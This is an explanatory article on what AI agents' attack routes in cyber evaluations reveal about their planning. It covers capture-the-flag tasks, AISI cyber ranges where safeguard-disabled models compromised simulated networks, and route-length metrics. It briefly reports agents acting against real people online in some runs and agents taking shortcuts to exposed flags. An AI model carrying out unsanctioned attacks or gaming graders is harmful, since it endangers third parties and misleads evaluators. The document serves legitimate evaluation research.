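# What indirect multi-step attack paths reveal about AI agents' planning in evaluations

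## Cyber tests for AI agents and the idea of a route

A cyber evaluation of an AI agent tests how well the agent can break into computer systems. Evaluators give a language model a goal, some tools, and a target, which is either a deliberately vulnerable program or a simulated company network. Most published results are summarized as a single figure, the share of attempts in which the agent reached the goal. Evaluators usually also record the steps the agent took. These records can help answer whether agents go straight to the goal or take roundabout routes, what a long or repetitive route reveals about how an agent plans, and how a grader should score a route that the test's designers didn't expect.

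Agents have improved so fast that failures from even a year ago are a poor guide to their current limits. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run.

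### From prompt to score

In this field, an agent is a language model that works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and then issuing another. The model itself only produces text. Software called the harness carries its commands to a machine and returns the output. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, and the choice of harness can greatly affect the result. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, captured something of value in 3 of 40 simulated networks with one harness and in 37 with another.

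The simplest target is a capture-the-flag task (CTF), a security puzzle solved by retrieving a secret string, the flag. CTFs began as contests for people, and the first widely known one took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in 1996. According to Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, evaluators adopted CTFs because a program can grade them by checking whether the submitted string matches the flag, and because the results of public contests already provide a human baseline. Cybench, for example, is a collection of 40 tasks from four competitions, and the first human team to solve each one took between 2 minutes and 25 hours.

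Ghanem, who designs tests at AISI, also points out that a typical CTF task runs on a few small virtual servers, each visible from all the others, with few false leads and little need to explore. This leaves an agent little room to take an indirect route.

A cyber range is a larger environment. *Cyber Ranges*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines ranges as interactive simulations of an organisation's network, systems and applications, in which people can practise safely and legally. The ones Ghanem describes have several operating systems and firewalls between their parts. An agent may have to back out of a dead end, or use what it learned in one part of the network in another. One AISI range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates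 that the attack would take a human about 20 hours.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. AISI publishes Inspect, a framework for building such tests. In the CTF example in Inspect's guide, AISI gives the model a command line, a to-do list, three tries at the answer and two sentences of instruction, which say that it is a CTF player and should explore the system and find the flag. The model then reasons, acts and observes in a loop until it submits an answer, as AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* explains. A grader compares the answer with the flag and records a score. Evaluators repeat the task because the same agent can succeed in one run and fail in another. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish The Last Ones, did so in 3 of its 10 runs.

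The full record of a run is called the trajectory. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counts the agent's actions and the observations that came back, while Anthropic also includes the model's reasoning where it is visible. The difference matters when reconstructing a route, because an agent sometimes produces a correct flag in its reasoning before it has seen the flag on any machine.

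A run can also end because its budget has run out. Evaluators cap the number of turns, the time, the money or the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that caps keep tests affordable and comparable. Caps also rest on the assumption that a larger budget would change little, which has been failing for models released since about November 2025. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's experiment were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones on less than 30 million tokens.

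The caps vary widely between studies. The original Cybench tests stopped an agent after 15 rounds of command and response. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) capped spending at $3 an attempt. By contrast, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

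Caps and harness design affect what a route can reveal. An agent that finds a sound route but follows it inefficiently may hit the cap and score the same zero as an agent with no idea where to go. Waste early in a run can also use up tokens later, because many harnesses include the model's own history in its input at each turn, and AISI's *setting limits* explains that Inspect by default counts all tokens, including those the model reads. Other harnesses discard most of the history, such as the Cybench harness, which kept only the opening prompt and the last three exchanges. An agent with that memory has no direct way of knowing that it tried the same thing ten commands ago, so if it repeats itself, this may be due as much to the harness as to the model's planning.

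### Actions, moves and routes

Suppose a courier has to fetch a file from the archive on the third floor of an office building she has never entered. Each thing she does, such as trying a handle or reading a notice, is an action. A move is a change in what she can reach or what she knows, such as the stairwell door opening or her learning from a notice that the archive key is in the porter's lodge. A move may take one action or fifty. Her route is the sequence of moves from the street to the file: into the lobby, into the lodge for the key, up the stairs, and into the archive.

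Now suppose she tries forty handles on the ground floor, several of them twice, before she finds the lodge, and then goes directly upstairs. She has taken well over forty actions to make four moves, though the building may not offer a shorter route. A second courier never tries a wrong handle. He takes the service lift to the roof, comes down a fire escape to the second floor, crosses two departments, borrows a key there and climbs back up, which takes perhaps a dozen actions and seven or eight moves. He looks like the better navigator if we count actions, but she does if we compare their routes on a floor plan.

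(The boundary is blurrier than the example makes it look. A locked door tells the courier something as well, at least the first time she tries it. The counts above include only moves that opened a way forward, and anyone who counts moves in a real trajectory has to decide how small a piece of knowledge to admit.)

The moves in a cyber range have standard names. An agent gains a foothold on one machine, finds credentials, uses them to move to another machine, and eventually reaches the objective. Each move can take many commands, and the literature uses "step" for both the moves and the individual commands. Milner and colleagues use it for an action, meaning a single tool call and its result, whereas the 32 steps of The Last Ones are milestones in an attack. A complete run of The Last Ones needed at least 30 million tokens, an average of nearly a million per milestone. A "30-step run" in one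 paper and a "30-step attack" in another may therefore differ in size by orders of magnitude.

Incalmo, the harness that took Claude Sonnet 4 from 3 networks to 37, uses this distinction. Its designers first studied why existing systems failed on simulated networks and found that 47% to 90% of the commands were irrelevant to the task. In Incalmo, the model plans using five kinds of high-level task, such as moving to another machine or finding information, and specialised helper agents turn each task into commands. These tasks are close to moves, but a task that fails changes nothing, so it isn't a move. When the designers removed the high-level tasks, success fell to zero.

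The experiment suggests, but does not prove, that the models could already plan and failed only at writing the commands. Incalmo also keeps track of the network for the model and suggests viable next steps from a map of possible attacks, and removing those services hurt performance badly too. The figures on irrelevant commands do not show that the models were wasting commands along a good route. The older systems seldom made much progress, so much of the waste may have come from having no route at all.

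More recently, Milner and colleagues sorted the actions of six strong 2026 models on CTFs by phase of attack. Reconnaissance, which means looking around, made up 52% of the actions, analysing possible weaknesses 19%, and exploiting them 15%. Reconnaissance is how an agent learns where it can go, and a command that turns up something new is part of a move. Reconnaissance is wasted when it repeats earlier looking and finds nothing. A breakdown by phase can't separate the two, so the 52% figure doesn't show that agents waste half their effort.

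### The intended route and the score

The courier's building has an official route to the archive, through reception with a visitor's badge. Most cyber tests also have an official route, called the intended route, which the task's designers planned for practical reasons.

A task must be solvable. The designer of a CTF plants a weakness, or chooses software that has one, with an idea of how a player will use it. Anthropic recommends also writing a reference solution for every task, a known answer that passes all the graders, to show that the task can be done and that the grading works. Without one, a designer whose agents all fail can't easily tell a hard task from a broken one. In Anthropic's experience, when a frontier model fails every one of many runs, the task is usually broken.

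Cybench also bases partial credit on the intended route. To measure how far a failed agent got, it splits a task into smaller questions about that route with fixed answers, such as which credentials leaked or which file contains the insecure code. An agent that reaches the flag another way may never learn those answers.

Coherence also matters in ranges. Ghanem gives the example of a document on one machine that reveals the layout of another part of the network. Such clues only work if somebody has thought about the order in which an intruder will find them, so he thinks software that assembles ranges automatically from stock parts has trouble producing them.

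Some of the newest tests have no intended route. AISI planted none in Zero Energy, the range that the two OpenAI models solved. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, describes a suite called FrontierCyber. In it, the agent faces current off-the-shelf software and hardware, with a goal that the testers can verify and no predefined path to it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones. Evaluators can't compare an agent's route with the designers' plan in tests like these, so they have to judge its length some other way.

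A pass or fail result doesn't show the route an agent took, whether or not the test's designers had planned one. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* uses the term "surface pass" for a run that gets full credit from the grader, whatever the process behind it. Milner and colleagues investigated such passes in CTFs by tracing where each of 1,056 recovered flags, from 240 challenges, had first appeared. The agent had obtained 72.9% of the flags through an attack it carried out. It had worked out another 10.9% in its reasoning, and human reviewers confirmed the derivations. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support, mostly because the flag was exposed somewhere and the agent read it. A handful of flags came from memory or from a solution published online.

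Language models sorted the cases, so the percentages are slightly uncertain. When security researchers re-judged a sample of 92 without seeing the models' verdicts, they agreed with 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the cases with no evidence of an attack. Errors of that size wouldn't account for the shortcuts. The problem is also visible in two challenges where all six models recovered the flag and none carried out the intended attack. A scoreboard would show the same result for both, although the flag was simply exposed in one and every model derived it properly in the other.

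The same loss of information occurs outside security. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that programming agents with the same solve rate can take different paths through the code they are repairing. *TraceGraph* (2026) maps the trajectories of five models on 427 tasks onto shared graphs and also finds differences in how models navigate that the overall scores don't show.

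A failing score can be just as uninformative. An agent that found the weakness and reproduced it but failed at the last stage gets the same zero as one that found nothing. Sometimes the failing agent has even found a better solution than the designers did. Anthropic describes a customer-service test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to deal with a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the designers had thought possible, but the grader marked the run as a failure.

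## Routes through simulated networks

If each machine in a simulated network leads to exactly one other, every agent that succeeds takes the same route, and the trajectories differ only in the mistakes made along the way. When there are several routes, an agent has to choose among them, and its choice reveals something about how it plans. Designers largely determine which routes are available before the first run, mainly by deciding whether to plant one.

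Designers plant a route by putting weaknesses and clues into the network so that each one an agent finds brings the next within reach. They then know that the test is solvable, and they can measure how far an agent got. But they have also done part of the planning themselves, so an agent may get a long way by following the newest clue without thinking more than one move ahead.

### The Last Ones

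The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended simulated network with a planted attack route of 32 steps. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole route in three of its ten runs in April 2026 and averaged 22 steps across the ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Most of the gap between the two models' averages comes from Mythos Preview's three complete runs. Those runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or just under 18 each. Its failed runs therefore got only slightly further, on average, than Opus 4.6's runs. Mythos Preview's overall average of 22 steps is easy to misread because there may not have been a single run that stopped about two-thirds of the way through the attack.

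The averages also don't show why the other runs stopped. AISI allowed each run 100 million tokens, and The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that performance was still rising at that limit. Some of the seven may have been on a good route when they ran out of tokens.

Long chains also magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose, unrealistically, that the 32 steps come strictly in order and that an agent has the same independent chance *r* of getting past each one. It then finishes with probability *r*^32. Finishing 3 runs in 10 corresponds to an *r* of about 96%. A later joint assessment recorded one success in 10 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which corresponds to about 93%. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had managed 6 in 10, or about 98%. Scores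 of 1, 3 and 6 out of 10 look like very different levels of skill, but on this model they amount to a spread of five percentage points in how reliably an agent takes the next step. (With ten runs each, luck could also account for much of the difference, particularly between 3 and 6.)

The same model also predicts that an agent with an *r* of 96% should complete about 18 steps on average, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. If it finished as often as predicted but got further on average, its failures must have come later in the chain than they would if every step were equally hard. One explanation is that the early steps were easy and a few later ones were hard, but ten runs are too few to establish this. A safer conclusion is that the difficulty of a long route can be concentrated in one or two places, and an average over all the steps won't show where.

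A step count, like Cybench's partial credit, is a form of checkpoint scoring tied to the designers' route. An agent that found a way to bypass a third of the steps might score lower than one that completed them, depending on how the graders treated skipped steps.

### The blocked step in Cooling Tower

AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, centres on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery in places like factories and power stations. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April. This appears to show that the model could break into an office network but couldn't attack industrial equipment.

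According to AISI, the model got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections, not on the parts specific to operational technology. The runs therefore don't measure how well it can hack industrial systems.

An agent's chance of completing a range like this is its chance of getting through the IT sections multiplied by its chance of getting through the industrial ones once there. If the first chance is zero, the product is zero whatever the second is, so an agent that can't get through the IT sections may still be good at the industrial ones.

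In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It may well have been better at attacking industrial systems, but the score would have risen just as much if only its IT skills had improved and the industrial skills had already been there, untested, in April. The April and May results can't distinguish these cases. Evaluators could do so by starting some runs past the obstacle, with the earlier access already granted, and comparing them with complete runs.

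The problem also affects conclusions about planning. An agent that stops at one obstacle may have had a sound plan for everything after it, or no plan at all. The trajectory will contain little evidence of which, because the agent never reached the steps that would have required a plan. Someone who reads only the April score might conclude, without good evidence, that the agent couldn't plan a long attack.

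### What designers know about their own networks

Designers know that a planted route will work, but they don't necessarily know the other working routes, even though they built the network and can log in to every machine on it.

*AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much work it takes to create attack routes. The paper comes from a cyber testing centre of the Singapore Armed Forces that helps to prepare large exercises in which human defenders practise detecting an attack and recovering from it. One exercise in 2025 needed two attack routes for a three-day scenario. Creating them took up to 30 person-months of expert work, although the IT part of the network had only 46 machines in four compartments.

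AEGIS automates much of this work. It scans every machine from the inside, looks up known weaknesses in the software it finds, and has a language model suggest likely configuration mistakes. An agent then tries each attack separately against the real machine, and the system discards those that fail. Finally, AEGIS looks for ways to combine the remaining attacks into a route.

The last stage is based on a simple formal model of an attack in progress. Tung and colleagues describe the attacker's position as the set of machines it controls, counting ordinary and administrator control of a machine separately. The attacker can use an attack if it already has the required access and the network lets the relevant machines connect. A successful attack adds any new access to the set, and a failed one leaves the set unchanged. In this model, a successful attack that brings new access counts as a move,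 but the set doesn't include information the attacker has learned.

With 46 machines and two levels of control on each, there are 2^92 possible combinations of control, or about 5 × 10^27. Nearly all are unreachable or pointless, but the sensible ones are still far too many to check by hand. AEGIS searches them with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries different branches and gives more attempts to those that have gone well so far. It has to be selective because each trial is a real attack on a real machine and takes minutes, while a simulated one would take milliseconds. The search produces an incomplete list of working routes.

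The labour Tung and colleagues describe strongly suggests that designers can't know every route through their own network, although that conclusion isn't in their paper. A deeper obstacle is that AEGIS takes its software attacks from public sources, so its map will never include a route that depends on an unpublished weakness. Which routes exist depends partly on what the attacker knows or can work out, so a list that was complete for a mediocre attacker would have gaps for a better one.

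(In the exercise itself, participants found AEGIS's routes comparable to human-written ones in how much they taught, and in how engaging, believable and challenging they were. That is good evidence that the routes were useful for training, and no evidence about how many the system missed.)

Before building AEGIS, its designers tested whether two existing agent harnesses could find a route through this network. Cochise specialises in attacks across several machines, and OpenHands is a general programming agent. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, and each had three runs of between 2 and 5.5 hours. Both were good at reconnaissance, but Cochise never gained a foothold. OpenHands gained one in every run but never moved on to another machine inside the network.

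The agents Tung and colleagues studied remembered what they had learned during reconnaissance but then made poor choices. The researchers saw little of the forgetting that earlier studies had blamed for such failures. Cochise ruled out attacks because of a version number when it could have tried them, and it spent its time on unpromising weaknesses in one server when it could have looked at other machines. OpenHands lost its connection eight times over the three runs to the machine it had broken into. Each time, it repeated the same attack to get back in and carried on exploring without first trying to make the connection more stable. The repeated attacks would look aimless on a chart of commands, but they show that the agent knew how to get in and had not planned for losing access.

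The comparison with human experts calls for some caution because the experts were Tung and colleagues themselves, who judged what a skilled tester would typically have done in the agent's place. No human attempted the network under the same conditions. Infrastructure faults ended all the runs, and a failure counted against the agent whenever a human would have succeeded. Sonnet 4.5 is also well behind the models of late 2026. The study is better read as a description of how planning can fail on a real network than as an estimate of how often it fails now.

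### Zero Energy

AISI built its newest range without planting an attack route in it. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim is to test whether a model can find and exploit a route by itself in a company network that experts have designed and reviewed for security. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build the range and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months.

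Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains. An agent started on an attacker's machine that could reach the network but had no login credentials. Its objective was administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain, which it demonstrated by recovering a specific administrator's credential. As Zorz stresses, AISI gave the agents only this objective.

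GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caveat that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The two successful models differed mainly in speed. GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 42.6 hours and cost $429, both more than two and a half times GPT-6.2 Astra's figures. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

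Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. As Thesis9 points out, this compares breaking into a network with building one. An estimate of how long skilled human attackers would take, like the one AISI made for The Last Ones, would be more useful.

Three features of the test limit what the routes can show. First, the models ran with their safeguards disabled, meaning the training and filters that normally make a model refuse to help with hacking. The results therefore don't describe what the public versions would do. Disabling the safeguards does help with studying planning, since a run that ends in a refusal contains no route to study.

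The Zero Energy network also had no security team, human or AI, to watch for intruders or respond to them, though its machines had automated protection. It therefore only partly fixes the weak representation of defensive monitoring, which Ghanem listed among the faults of CTFs. Without defenders, a long detour only uses more of an agent's time and tokens. In a monitored network, each additional machine an intruder touches is another chance of getting caught, so an agent planning to succeed would favour shorter or quieter routes. Agents in Zero Energy had little reason to do so, and a roundabout route there would be weak evidence of whether an agent could have found a more direct one.

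The error in the network's configuration most affects how to interpret the routes. It let the agents reach protected internal systems from their starting machine without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. AISI says the agents effectively began from assumed compromise, as though an intruder already had a foothold. They therefore largely skipped the first of the usual stages of an attack (foothold, credentials, movement, objective). The runs are good evidence of what these models can do once inside a hardened network, but they provide little evidence about whether the models could have got in.

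The error also shows how little designers can know about their own networks. Specialists spent five months designing, building and securing this one, and a national agency reviewed its architecture, yet it still contained an unintended opening. In one sense, then, an agent that used the opening was using the range for its intended purpose.

Other caveats come from differences between this network and a real company's. It was small, with no cloud services, no real users and no forgotten old systems. Thesis9 observes that a smaller network has fewer ways in but is also easier to navigate. The machines lacked the newest security updates, and AISI had turned off one built-in Windows protection because it worked badly with the range's virtual machines. Internet access was off throughout, so these routes stayed inside the range. In AISI's *Incident Report*, by contrast, agents in 10 of 122 runs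 of another challenge acted against real people and organisations online.

### What an unplanted route adds

Success on Zero Energy rules out one explanation of success on The Last Ones, that agents were only following a trail of clues along a planted route. Zero Energy had no such trail, so the agents had to decide which parts of the network to investigate and what a discovery in one place might make possible in another. The designers did not plan this result and contributed to it only through their mistakes.

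AISI's description of how the agents worked supports the same conclusion. They formed hypotheses about the hardened systems, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI calls this "original and experimental security research" and says it hadn't seen such behaviour in its ranges before. The description doesn't fit well with recognition, in which an agent matches a target to a familiar pattern and goes straight for the usual weakness.

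Search is harder to rule out. An agent can try one thing after another and watch what happens without having much of a model of the target, and a generous observer might call each attempt an experiment. An agent that understood the target would make predictions that usually came true, and would change its plan sensibly when they didn't. AISI's qualitative summary of the trajectories makes understanding more plausible, but it doesn't include a count of right and wrong predictions.

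A network without a planted route can also have an easy one. Accidental weaknesses can be as ordinary as deliberate ones, and the designers don't know how ordinary the accidental ones are. The best evidence that Zero Energy was hard is that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. This shows that the range separates the older model from the two newer ones, but not what kind of ability separates them, since either insight or persistence over a run of 15 or 40 hours could explain the difference.

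Neither Zorz nor Thesis9 reports how much the routes varied from run to run, which makes the agents' planning harder to judge. If 23 successful runs reached the objective in several different ways, the agents were navigating the network in some general sense. If all 23 relied on the same accidental opening, the agents found that opening reliably, but this is weaker evidence of planning. The published times don't resolve the question. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took about a third as long as its median run, which could mean that it found a shorter route or that it found the usual one sooner.

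Consistent results on one network don't show how an agent would do on another. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would usually beat Zero Energy again (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 78%). Irregular's FrontierCyber suite gives better evidence of breadth because it includes many real products. GPT-6 Astra's success rate there was 63% on the easy challenges and 30% on the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So the newer model's advantage on targets without planted vulnerabilities extends beyond Zero Energy. But GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the medium challenges, despite its perfect record on AISI's range.

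AISI plans to give the next version of Zero Energy two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold already established inside it. Comparing results from the two would show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in and how much in moving around afterwards. The second starting point would also guard against the Cooling Tower problem, because an agent that couldn't break in could still be tested inside the network.

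## Measuring route length and repetition

To call an agent's route roundabout, an evaluator has to compare its length with that of a shorter route that would also have worked. The evaluator can't read either length directly from a trajectory without first deciding which actions count as moves and what other moves were available. Most methods for doing this come from research on programming agents, network security and robot navigation rather than from AI hacking tests.

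### From actions to moves

Programming agents leave much the same kind of log as hacking agents. For *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that turns these logs into graphs. It first separates any commands that the agent chained together and sent as one. Each distinct command, with its arguments, then becomes a node, and arrows connect the nodes in the order the agent ran them. If the agent repeats a command exactly, the program draws an arrow back to the existing node, forming a loop. The program also labels each node with the phase of the work: locating the bug, patching it or checking the patch.

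The phase a command belongs to can depend on when the agent runs it. Running a test before the agent has edited anything is part of locating the bug, while running the same test afterwards is part of checking the patch. Similarly, in hacking logs, the first login to a machine is a move, but a second login with the same command usually isn't.

In *Graphectory Viewer*, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) applied the method to 3,973 trajectories. The logs averaged 35,664 lines, and the graphs averaged about 35 nodes. Merging repeated actions explains only part of the difference in size, since it shrank the graphs by 10% to 28% on average, depending on the harness and model.

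They also asked five people to find particular features in sets of 25 trajectories, such as a command that the agent had repeated at least 20 times. With an ordinary text viewer and a ten-minute limit, they got 2 of 25 answers right. With the graphs, they got 21. The participants always used the graphs second, and the questions suited a visual tool, so the test probably exaggerates the benefit. Still, the text viewer score casts doubt on any impression of an agent's repetitiveness formed by skimming its logs.

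The nodes in these graphs are still actions. *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, gets closer to moves by treating each distinct screen as a state. In a sample of 5,000 trajectories, the median trajectory had 19 actions but only 5 transitions between screens. An evaluator of a hacking agent can similarly define states by the agent's access and knowledge. Actions that change neither belong to the next move, or to no move if the agent gives up first.

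Evaluators must also decide whether to count dead ends, such as when an agent takes over a machine, finds it useless and goes back. The takeover is a real move, but the objective didn't depend on it. Counting only the moves that the objective depended on, as in the example of the two couriers, measures how direct the route was. Counting every move, as researchers in robot navigation do, also includes the detours the agent made while finding that route. Either method is defensible, as long as figures from one aren't compared with figures from the other.

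### Attack graphs

An attack graph is a map of the ways to break into a network. In the late 1990s, Phillips and Swiler proposed one in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*. Each node is a possible state of an attack, such as which machines the attacker has reached and with what level of access. Each edge is a change of state caused by a single action.

Sheyner, Haines and colleagues (2002), in *Automated generation and analysis of attack graphs*, showed how to generate such graphs by computer. Security testers had been drawing them by hand, which was tedious and became impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. The formal definition, in the copy of the paper that Longstaff and Wing (2004), in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, reprint, has four parts:

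- a set of states
- a set of possible transitions from one state to another
- a set of initial states
- a set of success states, in which the intruder has achieved the goal

An attack is any sequence of transitions from an initial state to a success state. For agents, each transition is called a move and each complete sequence is called a route. The state includes both the intruder's access and its knowledge, so learning something useful can count as a move.

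These graphs grow quickly. The first example Sheyner and colleagues tried had two target machines and four kinds of attack. Its 91 yes-or-no variables allow 2^91 combinations, of which only 101 were reachable. After they added two machines, four more kinds of attack and some new weaknesses, the graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Their algorithm provably produces a graph of every attack possible in the model. Like AEGIS, it misses attacks that depend on weaknesses left out of the model.

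To place a trajectory on an attack graph, an evaluator starts at the initial state and follows an edge each time the agent's access or knowledge changes. Actions that change neither leave the agent in the same state. If a change matches no edge, the graph is incomplete, and the evaluator has to add the missing edge before measuring anything.

The graph also provides measures of the network itself. In *Extending Attack Graph-Based Security Metrics and Aggregating Their Application*, Idika and Bhargava discuss the shortest path length, the number of paths and the mean path length, and find that each can mislead if used alone.

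Suppose a network has two routes to the objective, one of 4 moves and one of 7. Its shortest path is 4, its number of paths is 2 and its mean path length is 5.5. Careless changes then open three more routes of 9 moves each. The shortest path is still 4, so it does not reflect the change. The number of paths rises to 5, but it would also be 5 if each new route were only one move long. The mean rises to 7.6, which makes the network look harder to attack even though it is now more exposed. Idika and Bhargava therefore recommend using several measures together.

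A short route isn't necessarily an easy one either. Phillips and Swiler let each edge carry a weight, such as the attacker's estimated chance of success, or the time or effort required. If the four moves of the short route each succeed 70% of the time, independently, an attacker completes it about 24% of the time. If the seven moves of the long route each succeed 95% of the time, an attacker completes it about 70% of the time, so a sensible attacker would take the long route. Idika and Bhargava add that an attacker may take a longer route because they don't know about the short one, expect defenders to be watching it, or have skills that suit the machines on the longer one.

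The weights are hard to estimate, however. Idika and Bhargava argue that there is no sound way yet to derive an attacker's effort, so they count the weaknesses an attacker has to exploit and treat the total as a lower bound on the difficulty. An unweighted count of moves should also be read as a lower bound.

### Success weighted by path length

Researchers in robot navigation faced a similar measurement problem. A robot has to find its way to a place or an object in a building, and the researchers want to know both whether it arrives and how directly. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended a single score called success weighted by path length, or SPL:

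$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \, \frac{l_i}{\max(p_i, l_i)}$$

Here *N* is the number of runs. For each run, *S* is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, *l* is the length of the shortest route, and *p* is the length of the route the agent took. A successful run along the shortest route scores 1, a successful run of twice that length scores 0.5, and a failed run scores 0.

The robot must also signal that it has finished, because Anderson and colleagues wanted to exclude robots that reach the goal by chance without recognising it. In a CTF, the agent gives this signal by submitting the flag.

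Suppose three runs attempt a task whose shortest known route has 4 moves. The fewest actions in any known solution is 20, so the same formula can score the runs by actions instead of moves. Run X succeeds in 4 moves but takes 60 actions to make them. Run Y succeeds in 7 moves and 25 actions. Run Z fails.

| Run | Outcome | Moves | Actions | Score by moves | Score by actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
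| X | Success | 4 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Y | Success | 7 | 25 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Z | Failure | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | | | 0.52 | 0.38 |

As with the two couriers, which agent comes out ahead depends on whether you count moves or actions. Actions are the better count for estimating what an agent will cost to run, and moves are better for judging whether it takes direct routes.

In robot navigation, too, distance and effort can differ. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that SPL doesn't count actions that leave the path length unchanged, such as pausing or turning on the spot, and that the shortest path isn't always the fastest. X's 56 extra actions likewise didn't lengthen its path.

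*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) lists further problems with SPL. Like a pass or fail result, SPL scores every failure as 0, so it can't show how far run Z got.

SPL also varies a lot between sets of runs, because a failed run scores zero. An agent that succeeds half the time, always by the shortest route, has a true SPL of 0.5. Over ten runs the standard error is about 0.16, so a measured score anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 would not be surprising.

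Finally, scores aren't comparable between short and long tasks. One unnecessary move lowers a successful run's score to 0.8 on a 4-move route but only to 0.97 on a 32-move route. An agent could therefore appear to navigate better on a large cyber range than on a small one while making the same number of unnecessary moves.

Anderson and colleagues call SPL stringent. They considered 0.5 a good score for a robot in a complex building it hadn't seen before, and suggested calibrating SPL by measuring people on the same task. A hacking agent also usually starts without a map, so some of its detours are needed to find out where things are.

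### Missing references, caps and discarded failures

Researchers can calculate the shortest route through a simulated building, but in a cyber range they usually know only the shortest route anyone has found. If someone later finds a 3-move route for the task above, X's score drops from 1 to 0.75, Y's drops to 0.43, and the mean drops from 0.52 to 0.39, even though the runs haven't changed.

The maximum in the formula can also hide the discovery of a shorter route. If X itself had found the 3-move route while the evaluators still believed that 4 moves was the minimum, it would have scored 1, the same as a run that took the known 4-move route. Evaluators should therefore look for runs in which *p* is less than *l* and publish the reference length with the score.

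Caps on the number of actions distort the score too. With a limit of 50 actions, X would have failed, Y would have succeeded, and the mean score by moves would have been 0.19. A cap also keeps the longest runs from counting as successes, so successful routes look more efficient than they would without it.

Some studies avoid the zeros by leaving out failures. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) divides the number of steps a web-browsing agent took by a reference length, and averages this ratio over successful tasks only. On this measure, OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference, while other agents took about as many as the human. The other agents tended to commit to one approach and got stuck when it failed, whereas Operator explored more in order to finish more tasks. Their lower ratios therefore don't show that they were better at finding their way.

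The same thing happens with the three runs above. The average ratio of moves to the shortest route is 1.375 over the successes alone, because Z failed and is excluded. If Y had failed as well, the ratio would have improved to a perfect 1. Much of the wandering also occurs in failed runs. For three of the web agents, including Operator, failed tasks took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones, mainly because of repeated actions and unexpected pop-up windows. Evaluations that report a length ratio should also report the success rate, and preferably the lengths of the failed runs.

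### Agent and human step counts on ordinary computer tasks

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) is one of the most careful published comparisons of agents' step counts with a minimum. It uses OSWorld, a set of 369 office tasks on an ordinary desktop computer, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, and gives the fewest steps a person would need for each. Two graduate students wrote the solutions, checked each other's, and carried them out on the test machines to confirm that they passed.

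Steps were counted in two ways. The first counts every click or piece of typing as a step. The second groups all the actions that a user could take from the same view of the screen into one step. Tasks in the spreadsheet program average 13.2 single actions but only 4.5 groups, while tasks in the image editor average 2.8 single actions and 2.0 groups. The average spreadsheet task is therefore nearly five times as long as the average image-editing task by the first count, but only a little over twice as long by the second.

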